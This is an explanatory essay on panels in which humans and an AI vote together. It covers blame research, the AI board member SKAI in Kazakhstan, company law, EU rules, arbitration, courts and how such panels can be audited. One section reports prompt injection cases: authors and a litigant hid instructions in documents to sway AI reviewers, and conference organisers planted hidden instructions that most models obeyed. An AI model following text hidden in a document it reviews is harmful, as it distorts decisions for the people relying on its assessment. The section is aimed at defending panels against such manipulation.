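In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people divide blame between a human and a machine. Participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian while two drivers, each either a human or a machine, shared control. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. This suggests that people may blame the AI on a mixed panel too little when it and a human make the same mistake.

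A human who disagrees with an AI and turns out to be wrong also faces a penalty. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked people to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The scan and the mistake were the same for every juror, but the information about the AI varied.

| What jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
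| The radiologist did not use one | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It found the bleed | 73% |
| It found the bleed, and jurors learned how often its warnings were false | 49% |

The AI's agreement gave the radiologist little protection, since the difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance, but its disagreement did considerable damage. McLaughlin and Spiess include this extra penalty for a failed override in their model. The last row suggests a simple remedy, which is to tell jurors how often the AI raises false alarms. Jurors who knew this could see that a sensible radiologist might dismiss one. The same information made less difference in a second case, about a missed lung cancer.

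Voting order affects blame too, at least among humans. In 2015 Björn Bartling, Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy had people vote in turn on how to divide money between themselves and others who had no vote. Those who received too little could pay to punish individual voters, and they punished pivotal voters more than the rest. Some voters seemed to vote strategically so that someone later would have to cast the pivotal vote, a tactic that sealed votes rule out.

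In a laboratory experiment published in 2022, Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found that people could avoid punishment more easily by delegating a decision to a machine than to another person. This suggests that if the people who deploy an AI should carry its share of responsibility, ordinary reactions to a bad outcome may not make them do so.

None of these experiments involved a panel in which humans and an AI had separate votes. Meier, Wylie and Laham point out in *Who's to Blame?* that earlier research mostly studied either a single agent or a human supervising a machine, and that much less is known about cases in which both act autonomously. A voting AI is closer to the last case because no human on the panel supervises its vote. People might therefore blame it more than they would blame an AI assistant, or they might blame whoever gave it the vote.

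## What the law requires of panels that include AI

The law has to settle who may vote on a joint decision, whether a human must take part, and who can have the result overturned, even though moral theories can leave open who deserves blame. Samruk-Kazyna is a useful test case because Kazakhstan's government gave an AI a seat on the fund's board, although the company law that applies reserves such seats for people.

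### SKAI's seat on the board

Samruk-Kazyna introduced SKAI as an independent member with voting rights. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reported that SKAI would vote on strategic and financial decisions.

Other documents describe the position differently. HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a 2026 draft prospectus for Kazakhstan's national railway company, calls SKAI "an additional member on a pilot basis". Ospanov's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) says the fund told the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) that SKAI was an independent director. Samruk-Kazyna's sustainability report for 2025 lists SKAI among the eight board members but not among the four independent directors.

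KASE's figures for the size of the board include SKAI, although an "additional" member might not count towards it. KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025) gives a total of six after a director left on 25 September 2025, the day before SKAI's election. One more human joined in December, and KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025) gives a total of eight, which must include SKAI. He left in March 2026, and KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2026) gives seven. Another official joined in April, and KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) gives eight. Both 2026 totals are correct only if SKAI counts.

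### When SKAI's vote would decide

Under Kazakhstan's company law, each director has one vote and a simple majority of those attending decides, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter may also let the chair's vote break a tie. The table shows when SKAI's vote would change the result if everyone attended and nobody abstained.

| Humans on the board | Does the chair's vote settle ties? | When SKAI's vote matters |
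|---|---|---|
| Six | Makes no difference | The humans split 3–3, and SKAI decides |
| Seven | No | Four humans approve and three object, and SKAI can block the approval |
| Seven | Yes | The chair is in a minority of three, and SKAI can make that side win |

The board had six human members from SKAI's election until 20 December 2025, and again for a month in spring 2026, so SKAI could have broken ties in those periods. With seven human members, SKAI's influence depends on how the charter settles ties. If the chair, Kazakhstan's prime minister, has the deciding vote, SKAI can change a result only by helping him win a vote he would have lost, which makes it a poor check on the government.

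The fund's chief executive said that SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting, and the attendance figures suggest that it has voted since. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* reports 21 board meetings in 2025, five held in person and 16 in which directors voted by absentee ballot. SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings after its election, so at least one of the six must have been an absentee vote, and presumably somebody submitted a ballot for SKAI.

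The attendance table doesn't show how SKAI voted. A record of its votes should exist, because the company law requires minutes of in-person meetings to record each director's vote and requires the secretary to send directors copies of absentee ballots. But the law requires the company to keep that record and show it to directors on request, so the public may never see it.

### Could someone overturn the board's decisions?

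Article 54 of the company law allows only individuals to be directors and forbids them to transfer their functions to anyone else. When an association of minority shareholders raised SKAI's appointment, the fund replied that a special law lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. Ospanov, writing for the law firm Unicase, objects that the special law specifies who elects directors, but not who can be one. The general company law applies to anything the special law doesn't cover. The fund also says in its sustainability report that it selects directors by criteria that follow the company law.

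HKEX's *Summary of the Constitution of the Company*, another part of the railway company's draft prospectus, also states that only individuals may serve on the railway's own board. The prospectus therefore lists an AI on the parent company's board but excludes AI from the subsidiary's.

Ospanov is concerned that someone could challenge the board's decisions on procedural grounds, though he doesn't dispute SKAI's appointment. SKAI can't sign an absentee ballot, so a person has to sign for it, and a court might treat that as delegation. If the court then excluded SKAI's ballot, the board would have one fewer vote towards its quorum.

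Few people could bring such a case. A shareholder can challenge an unlawful board decision, but the fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. A director who missed the meeting or voted against the decision can also challenge it, but the government appoints the directors too. The risk to investors is therefore small. A successful challenge could still be expensive, because the board decides on bond issues, share sales and stakes in other companies. Ospanov recommends that investors ask for a written promise of compensation in case SKAI's participation invalidates a decision.

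Whatever SKAI's status, it is the human directors who are liable for losses they cause the company. Article 63 exempts directors who voted against the decision. It also protects those who relied on proper, up-to-date information and reasonably believed that a business decision would benefit the company. But a director who abstains on a major transaction and leaves it to SKAI and the others may be liable for inaction if it goes badly.

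The board may soon change again. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that the fund got a new chief executive on 1 December 2026, and that the same day President Tokayev criticised its boards of directors as ineffective. The government has a month to prepare reforms.

### Directors in Delaware and elsewhere

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, also requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. German law has the same rule for management and supervisory boards. Zhaoyi Li proposed AI agents as independent directors but, as Heminway notes, accepts that legislatures would first have to abandon such rules.

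Some places allow one company to be a director of another. Britain does, provided at least one director is human, and Ospanov reports that Kazakhstan's international financial centre in Astana also permits it. A company appointed this way could follow an AI's verdict on every vote. People could at least sue the company, though it might have little money.

A Delaware board can take an AI's advice, but directors who do so may lose a legal protection. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees or board committees. It also covers advice from any other person whom the company chose with reasonable care and whose expertise the directors reasonably trust. An AI doesn't obviously belong to any of these groups. The board can probably rely on a report that a finance director prepares with AI and stands behind,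 but a director who privately asks a chatbot about a merger has no such report to rely on.

A director who relies on an AI's advice isn't automatically liable for the decision, because the business judgement rule may still protect her. But she may have to show that she was informed. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found that directors were uninformed when they approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute talk. A director who had read only an AI's summary could be in a similar position.

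Delaware is also considering whether to allow companies run by an AI. A draft bill in the Delaware House of Representatives, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a class of "artificial intelligence companies" and test them under state supervision. Delaware's secretary of state and the founder of an AI company argued publicly for the proposal in July, in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026).

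Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes a plan for a new type of company whose legally recognised managers could be AI agents. Under the plan, many records that these companies gave to regulators would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and ordinary corporations would still need human directors. By mid-November nobody had introduced the bill for this plan. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee had asked the governor for documents about it.

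### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, decide who is eligible for public benefits or screen job applicants. The high-risk list doesn't include an AI that votes only on mergers and budgets, so company law would be a bigger obstacle than Article 14 for a European company that wanted its own SKAI.

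Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

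Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act doesn't specify whether one person must be able to override the AI alone. On the worked panel, a single human can't reverse the AI's verdict, but all three together can, and in the hybrid confirmation tree two can. Both arrangements seem compatible with Article 14, since the humans can always overrule the AI if they agree. An AI veto is much harder to defend, because even a unanimous human vote can't override it.

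The Act does require more than one human in one case, when an AI identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate, and that work includes many of the cases in which a wrong match does the most harm.

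The rule creates a hierarchy in which human checkers decide whether to confirm the AI's matches. One checker as accurate as the humans in the worked example would confirm 25% of the AI's wrong matches and 75% of its correct ones. If two such checkers worked independently and both had to confirm a match, they would confirm only 6.25% of the wrong matches, but also only 56% of the correct ones.

In practice, the second check probably removes fewer wrong matches than this. Requiring the two people to check "separately" can keep them from influencing each other, but both know that the AI has proposed a match. In the study by Shi and colleagues, seeing an AI's suggestion made people much less likely to answer correctly on items the AI got wrong. A better procedure would mix the AI's matches with pairs of faces it had rejected, so that the checkers couldn't assume a match was likely.

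### Decisions made solely by a machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions in which no human took part. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

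A panel can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having someone sign the AI's verdicts. European data protection authorities say the human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender might be unable to explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so.

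The court set no percentage for "draws strongly", but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. In the worked example, the AI's rejections are final less often than that under two of the voting rules. The AI rejects 180 of the 1,000 loan applications. Under the weighted majority, the panel approves 39 of these, about one in five, because all three humans vote to approve them. In the hybrid confirmation tree, the humans overturn 56. If the AI had a veto, they would overturn none, and a rejected applicant could plausibly argue that a machine alone had decided her case, even though three people had voted on it.

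To measure the AI's influence, a regulator should look at what happens when the human majority and the AI disagree, not only at how often the panel agrees with the AI. With sealed votes, the human majority would agree with the AI in 77.5% of evenly mixed cases without seeing its verdict, because both are usually right.

Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). Organisations may make most solely automated decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and ask for human intervention. Stricter limits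 remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender could therefore let the AI decide alone and offer a human review afterwards, whereas a lender in the EU would need one of the GDPR's exceptions.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the system, but the EU postponed them in 2026.

| Rule | Applies from |
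|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | 25 May 2018 |
| UK test of meaningful human involvement | 5 February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for uses such as lending, hiring, benefits and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

### Legal arbitration

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let one or more private arbitrators decide it instead of a court. The parties often choose arbitrators for their judgement, so arbitrators have a duty to decide personally. French law requires arbitrators in domestic cases to be natural persons. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's 2024 guidelines allow arbitrators to use AI but not to delegate any part of their personal mandate to it.

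Delegation and assistance can be hard to tell apart. Russia challenged awards of about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, arguing that the tribunal's human assistant had written much of the text. The Hague Court of Appeal rejected the objection in 2020 because the assistant's drafting didn't show that the arbitrators had failed to decide the case themselves. An arbitrator who decides a case herself and has an AI draft the reasons could make a similar argument, but one who adopts the AI's conclusion could not.

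In April 2025, John LaPaglia, a consumer who had lost an arbitration against the video game company Valve, asked a federal court in California to set aside the award, alleging that the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI. He said in his petition that the award cited facts that were untrue or not in the record, and that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT to write a short article. Neither point proves that an AI decided the case, because people also make mistakes and using a chatbot for one task doesn't mean using it for another. An arbitrator who discloses any use of AI in advance and keeps her own notes on the merits would be much easier to defend against such a claim.

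Parties can also agree to use an AI openly. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing. The AI analyses the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft, makes any changes and issues the final version. The parties' consent removes much of the objection about delegation, but the human arbitrator still sees the AI's answer before reaching her own. The evidence on anchoring suggests that her review would be more independent if she recorded a provisional decision before seeing the draft.

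An award also has to be enforceable abroad. Under the New York Convention, the treaty by which most countries enforce foreign awards, a court may refuse enforcement if the tribunal's composition didn't match the parties' agreement. If the parties agreed on three people and an AI effectively cast one of the votes, the loser could argue against enforcement on that ground.

### Courts

The case for a human decision is stronger in court, because litigants usually can't choose their judge or opt out of the procedures. The AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they help judges interpret facts and apply the law, and its preamble says that final decisions must remain "a human-driven activity". Guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for anything produced in their name.

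Courts have accepted AI as an adviser on similar terms. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a defendant's score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. But the score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. In 2024 Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judgment about an autistic child's medical care in which the judge had quoted answers from ChatGPT. The court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached and justified his decision before consulting the chatbot.

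The Colombian ruling favors having humans decide before they consult the AI, but a court can seldom verify that they did. A judge who asked the AI first could write the same judgment. The Wisconsin rule has a similar weakness, since people can find reasons for a decision even when something else influenced it.

### Do oversight rules make AI safer?

In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some prohibit decisions made solely by a machine, some require that people keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that all of them require oversight that people can't reliably provide, because people defer to bad advice and override good advice. He also argued that the policies make faulty tools look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human who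 has the final say. That person may take the blame if something goes wrong.

The trials described earlier only partly support the first point. Clinicians advised by an AI often did worse than the AI alone, but Britain's breast screening arbitrators were usually right when they overruled an AI, and Colorado's child protection teams seem to have used an algorithm well without always following it. Human oversight can work, but requiring it by law doesn't ensure that it will.

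Green would therefore require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public or its representatives would then review the plan and could reject it. This would delay useful tools as well as harmful ones. But a randomised trial of breast screening shows that good evidence can be gathered, at least where outcomes eventually become known. For decisions like those in child protection, agencies would have to rely on less direct measures.

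Johann Laux, a legal scholar, also starts from the unreliability of human overseers but looks for a remedy in the design of institutions. In 2023 he distinguished oversight in which a decision can't take effect without a human from oversight in which a human only corrects a machine's decisions. He then proposed six principles based on how democracies guard against abuse of power. They include requirements that overseers decide collectively, justify their decisions, hold their powers for limited periods and be open to challenge in court.

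Article 14 requires collective oversight only for biometric matches. Requiring it more widely would help most if the overseers judged separately, as in the hybrid confirmation tree, instead of both starting from the AI's verdict.

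## Keeping records and checking the panel over time

The accuracy a panel measures before it starts work may not last. Human members get used to the AI, the vendor changes the model, and applicants learn how to influence it. To notice any of this, the panel has to record each case in enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct the decision.

### What to record

| Item | What a reviewer can find out from it |
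|---|---|
| Each member's verdict before discussion | How accurate each member is alone, and how far their errors overlap |
| The AI's exact version, settings, instructions and input | Whether the model has changed, and whether it received anything the humans couldn't see |
| Every change of verdict, with a reason | Whether discussion and advice correct more mistakes than they cause |
| The decision rule, weights and threshold in force | Whether the panel applied its rule correctly, and what another rule would have decided |
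| Which members were pivotal | How often the AI's vote decides a case |
| Who signed the decision | Who has to explain it |
| The outcome, once known | Whether the decision was right |

The record is most useful when it links first verdicts, final decisions and outcomes. Campagner and colleagues point out that a human's first verdict, the AI's verdict and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. In one, a human starts with the right answer but adopts the AI's wrong one. If the panel kept only final votes, this would look like a mistake both had made independently. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* therefore recommends counting changes from right to wrong as well as corrections.

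Members should give reasons for agreeing with the AI as well as for overriding it, because agreeing is less work if only overrides need reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this safeguard among known remedies.

If the humans normally see the AI's verdict first, the panel should have people judge some cases without it. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes five people who reviewed AI-generated advertisements while another AI pointed out possible mistakes. They accepted 75% of its findings about the product shown. On other advertisements, only 46% of such findings matched the judgments of people who hadn't seen the AI's output. But nobody had judged the five reviewers' batch without that output, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the accepted findings were wrong.

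### Signs of failure

If a panel almost never overrides its AI, the AI may be excellent, or the human members may have stopped reading the files. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations, so a low override rate doesn't show that the AI is usually right. On the worked panel, all three humans would be expected to oppose the AI in about 56 of every 1,000 cases. If they do so in only five, someone should find out why.

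Another sign is that the humans disagree with the AI less often even though its accuracy hasn't changed. In the worked panel, the human majority should disagree with the AI in 22.5% of cases. The AI is wrong in 10% of cases, so humans who caught all its mistakes would disagree with it at least that often. If the disagreement rate falls below 10% and the AI is as accurate as before, the humans must be repeating some of its mistakes.

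Human verdicts may also drift towards the AI's. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who check computer code written by AI agents. Their approval rate for this code was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. They may have learned which changes were safe, though, so a panel needs to look at outcomes as well as approval rates.

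To test for drift, a panel can put each member's cases in chronological order and estimate how the chance of agreeing with the AI changes from one session to the next. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes such a method for medical readers, which accounts for differences in how much they agree with the AI at the start. Members can also come to rely on the AI less. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites research by Stevenson and Doleac in which an algorithm's recommendations influenced decisions less over time.

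The override rate doesn't show whether overrides improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large US city who could override an algorithm's advice to release or detain a defendant. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. Both groups overrode it about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The better judges seemed to make better use of information that the algorithm lacked.

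### What 30 overrides can show

Suppose three humans vote in secret on 1,000 cases, see an AI's verdict on each, and vote again. The second majority decides. The first majority and the AI disagree in 120 cases. The second majority sides with the AI in 90 of these and overrides it in 30. Suppose also that the correct answer to every case later becomes known.

| | Cases | Humans' first verdict right | AI right |
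|---|---|---|---|
| Humans override the AI | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Humans give way | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| All disagreements | 120 | 48 | 72 |

The panel decided 78 of the disputed cases correctly, 18 by overriding the AI and 60 by following it. If it had always followthe AI, it would have been right in 72, so the overrides added a net six correct decisions.

An auditor can't be confident that this gain will continue. Overrides improve accuracy only if more than 50% of them are right. Here 60% were right, but with only 30 overrides, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 75%.

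There is better evidence that the humans can tell when to insist on their own verdict. Their first verdicts were right in 40% of all disagreements, so if they had picked 30 at random to override, about 12 would have been right. Chance alone would produce 18 or more correct overrides only about 1% of the time. An audit of only the 30 overrides would miss this, because calculating the 40% also requires the 90 cases in which the humans gave way.

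People can do better than chance at choosing when to override an AI and still make the decisions worse overall. Overriding the AI lowered accuracy in the heart recordings that Campagner and colleagues analysed, even though clinicians were right more often in their overrides (41%) than in all their disagreements with the AI (32%).

The invented audit leaves other questions open:

- **Shared mistakes.** If the humans and the AI were wrong together in 60 of the 880 cases on which they agreed, those cases contain more than half of the panel's 102 mistakes. Auditing overrides can't reveal any of them.
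- **Unseen outcomes.** Suppose the cases are loan applications, and 20 of the overrides approved loans that the AI would have rejected. If 14 of those borrowers repaid, the bank knows that 14 overrides were right and six were wrong. It never learns about the ten applicants whom the humans rejected against the AI's advice, so the number of correct overrides could be anywhere from 14 to 24.
- **Harm.** If a false approval does ten times as much harm as a false rejection, the six bad loans did 60 units of harm, while the 14 good ones prevented only 14.
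- **Other aims.** A judge may detain someone for reasons besides the risk of reoffending, which *Man and machine* calls the "omitted payoff" problem. If a lending panel overrides its AI for a reason of policy, an auditor who looks only at repayment will misjudge the decision. The written reasons make it possible to separate such cases.

Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes, meaning what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The estimates came from the lenient judges' cases, which included people whom strict judges would have detained. The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency wouldn't count as a lack of skill. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. An organisation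 with many panels could assign cases at random and use the same method, but one small panel can't.

Audits should also break down results by members' experience where there are enough cases. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, consultants were right in 45% of their disagreements with an AI and junior residents in 33%. Groups may be right more often than individuals when they disagree with an AI. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five of seven radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 situations and were right in 76 of them.

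### When the AI changes

Updating the model amounts to replacing a panel member, even if the product keeps its name. The new version may have different error rates, or make more of the same mistakes as the humans. Even if the old and new versions each get 20 of 200 test cases wrong, they could disagree on as many as 40. The humans may also have learned when to distrust the old version, and that knowledge may now mislead them.

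The panel should therefore keep a private set of past cases with known outcomes and test each new version of the AI on it before that version votes. It should run the same test whenever the AI's instructions or cut-off change. The panel also needs the vendor's agreement not to change the model without notice.

As outcomes arrive, the panel can re-estimate its weights. Liu and Etesami published a method that repeats four steps:

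1. Estimate each member's accuracy from past scores, and add a margin for uncertainty that shrinks as scores accumulate.
2. Find the weights that would work best if these optimistic estimates were true.
3. Decide the next case by a vote with those weights.
4. Score every member's answer and add the scores to the record.

If each member's accuracy stays fixed, the average accuracy the method loses by not knowing the best weights in advance provably approaches zero as cases accumulate. When nine language models answered school maths problems, the method reached 92.7% accuracy, the same as with the best possible weights. The tests involved only language models and simulated members.

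An update breaks that assumption. Suppose an AI got 90 of 100 cases right and three humans each got 75 right. The correction for short records described earlier gives each human a weight of 1.07. The vendor then updates the AI, and the new version gets 35 of the next 50 cases right.

| Record used | AI's weight | Can the AI and one human outvote the other two? |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, 90 of 100 | 2.11 | Yes |
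| Both versions together, 125 of 150 | 1.58 | Yes |
| New version alone, 35 of 50 | 0.81 | No |

Each version of an AI member should have its own record. If the panel combines the old and new versions' records, the new version keeps voting power that only the old one earned. Liu and Etesami optimistically add a margin for uncertainty, but a panel that decides real cases might subtract it instead. The panel can still score the new version's verdicts while giving them little or no weight.

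Loans may take years to succeed or fail, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model again. The private test cases give an earlier warning, although they may not resemble new applications.

### Manipulation by applicants

People judged by a panel have a reason to influence its AI. Some researchers hid instructions in their papers, in text that software can read but people can hardly see, in case a reviewer asked an AI for an opinion. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reported 18 such manuscripts on a public preprint server. The true number was probably higher, because the searches looked for particular phrases and outsiders can't search papers submitted privately to conferences. One author defended the practice as a test for reviewers who misuse AI, but Lin rejects that defence because the instructions consistently favoured the authors.

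Hidden instructions to AI reviewers have continued to appear in papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a biomechanics paper whose preprint had one in a figure. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the paper for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

Koebler (2026) reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that a litigant in Connecticut hid instructions to AI in court documents. The court doesn't use AI to process documents, and a person there noticed the odd white space. The judge imposed a sanction, explaining that anything meant to influence a decision must be "said openly, on the record", where the other side can respond. That objection applies even if the AI ignores the instructions.

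Conferences have responded mainly with penalties. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, treats a hidden instruction that produces a favourable AI review as collusion. *Peer-review Ethics*, from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), allows the conference to reject every paper by the authors involved, even if some of them did not know about the instruction. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the chairs urge heads of research groups to check the papers they put their names to. ICML also runs software to detect hidden instructions, and tells reviewers who suspect one to report it and review the rest of the paper as normal.

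ICML's organisers have used the technique themselves. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe how they hid instructions in submitted papers telling any AI to include two particular phrases in its review. In tests before the deadline, most models complied more than 80% of the time. The organisers caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers submitted by some of those people. NeurIPS, another conference, also hid instructions in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer, who objects that such a trap "presumes bad faith".

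A panel can't rely on finding hidden text to prevent manipulation. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that AI reviewers vary widely in how easily hidden instructions sway them, and that rewording a paper without changing its content can also raise its score. The panel can reduce the risk by giving the AI only what a human reader can see and by keeping the human votes sealed. Manipulation may then appear as a cluster of cases that the AI approves and the humans reject. Adding a second AI protects the panel less, because the same text may influence both.

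### Suspension, quorum and appeal

The panel's written rules should let a named person suspend the AI without waiting for a meeting if the model changes unexpectedly or someone finds signs of manipulation. Failing a regular test can also be grounds for suspension. Suppose the panel gives its AI 50 new cases with known answers every three months and suspends it after 12 or more mistakes. An AI that is right 90% of the time would fail this test about once in 300 attempts. One whose accuracy had fallen to 70% would fail 86% of the time.

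The rules also need to specify how the panel decides without the AI. When ICML's organisers deleted the reviews that broke their rules, some papers needed new reviewers in the middle of the process. In the worked example, suspending the AI cuts the panel's accuracy from 92.8% to 84.4%, and restoring it would take a majority vote among seven independent humans. A panel that can't call on so many people could postpone cases that aren't urgent, or decide only those on which all three humans agree. The quorum should count only humans, so that excluding the AI's vote can't invalidate a meeting. Human members also need to decide cases without the AI from time to time to stay in practice.

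An appeal should go to people who haven't seen the AI's verdict or the first panel's votes. They can read the panel's reasons after recording their own verdicts. Only rejected applicants have a reason to appeal, so appeals correct false rejections but can also create false approvals. If the AI breaks ties, the panel in the worked example would reject about 65 good and 93 bad applications out of 1,000. The table shows what would happen if everyone the panel rejected appealed to three new humans whose errors were independent of the panel's.

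| Votes needed to overturn a rejection | False rejections corrected | False approvals added |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 55 | 14.5 |
| All three | 27 | 1.5 |

If a false approval is ten times as harmful as a false rejection, appeals decided by majority would do more harm than good, while appeals that need a unanimous vote would help.

Finally, the rules should name a person who answers for each part of the process:

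- an official for choosing the AI and approving each new version;
- whoever sets the weights and the approval threshold, for the balance between the two kinds of error;
- each human member for her own vote and reasons;
- the chair for applying the rule and explaining the decision;
- an auditor from outside the panel for checking the records.

The auditor shouldn't report to the official who chose the AI, because a bad audit would reflect on that choice.
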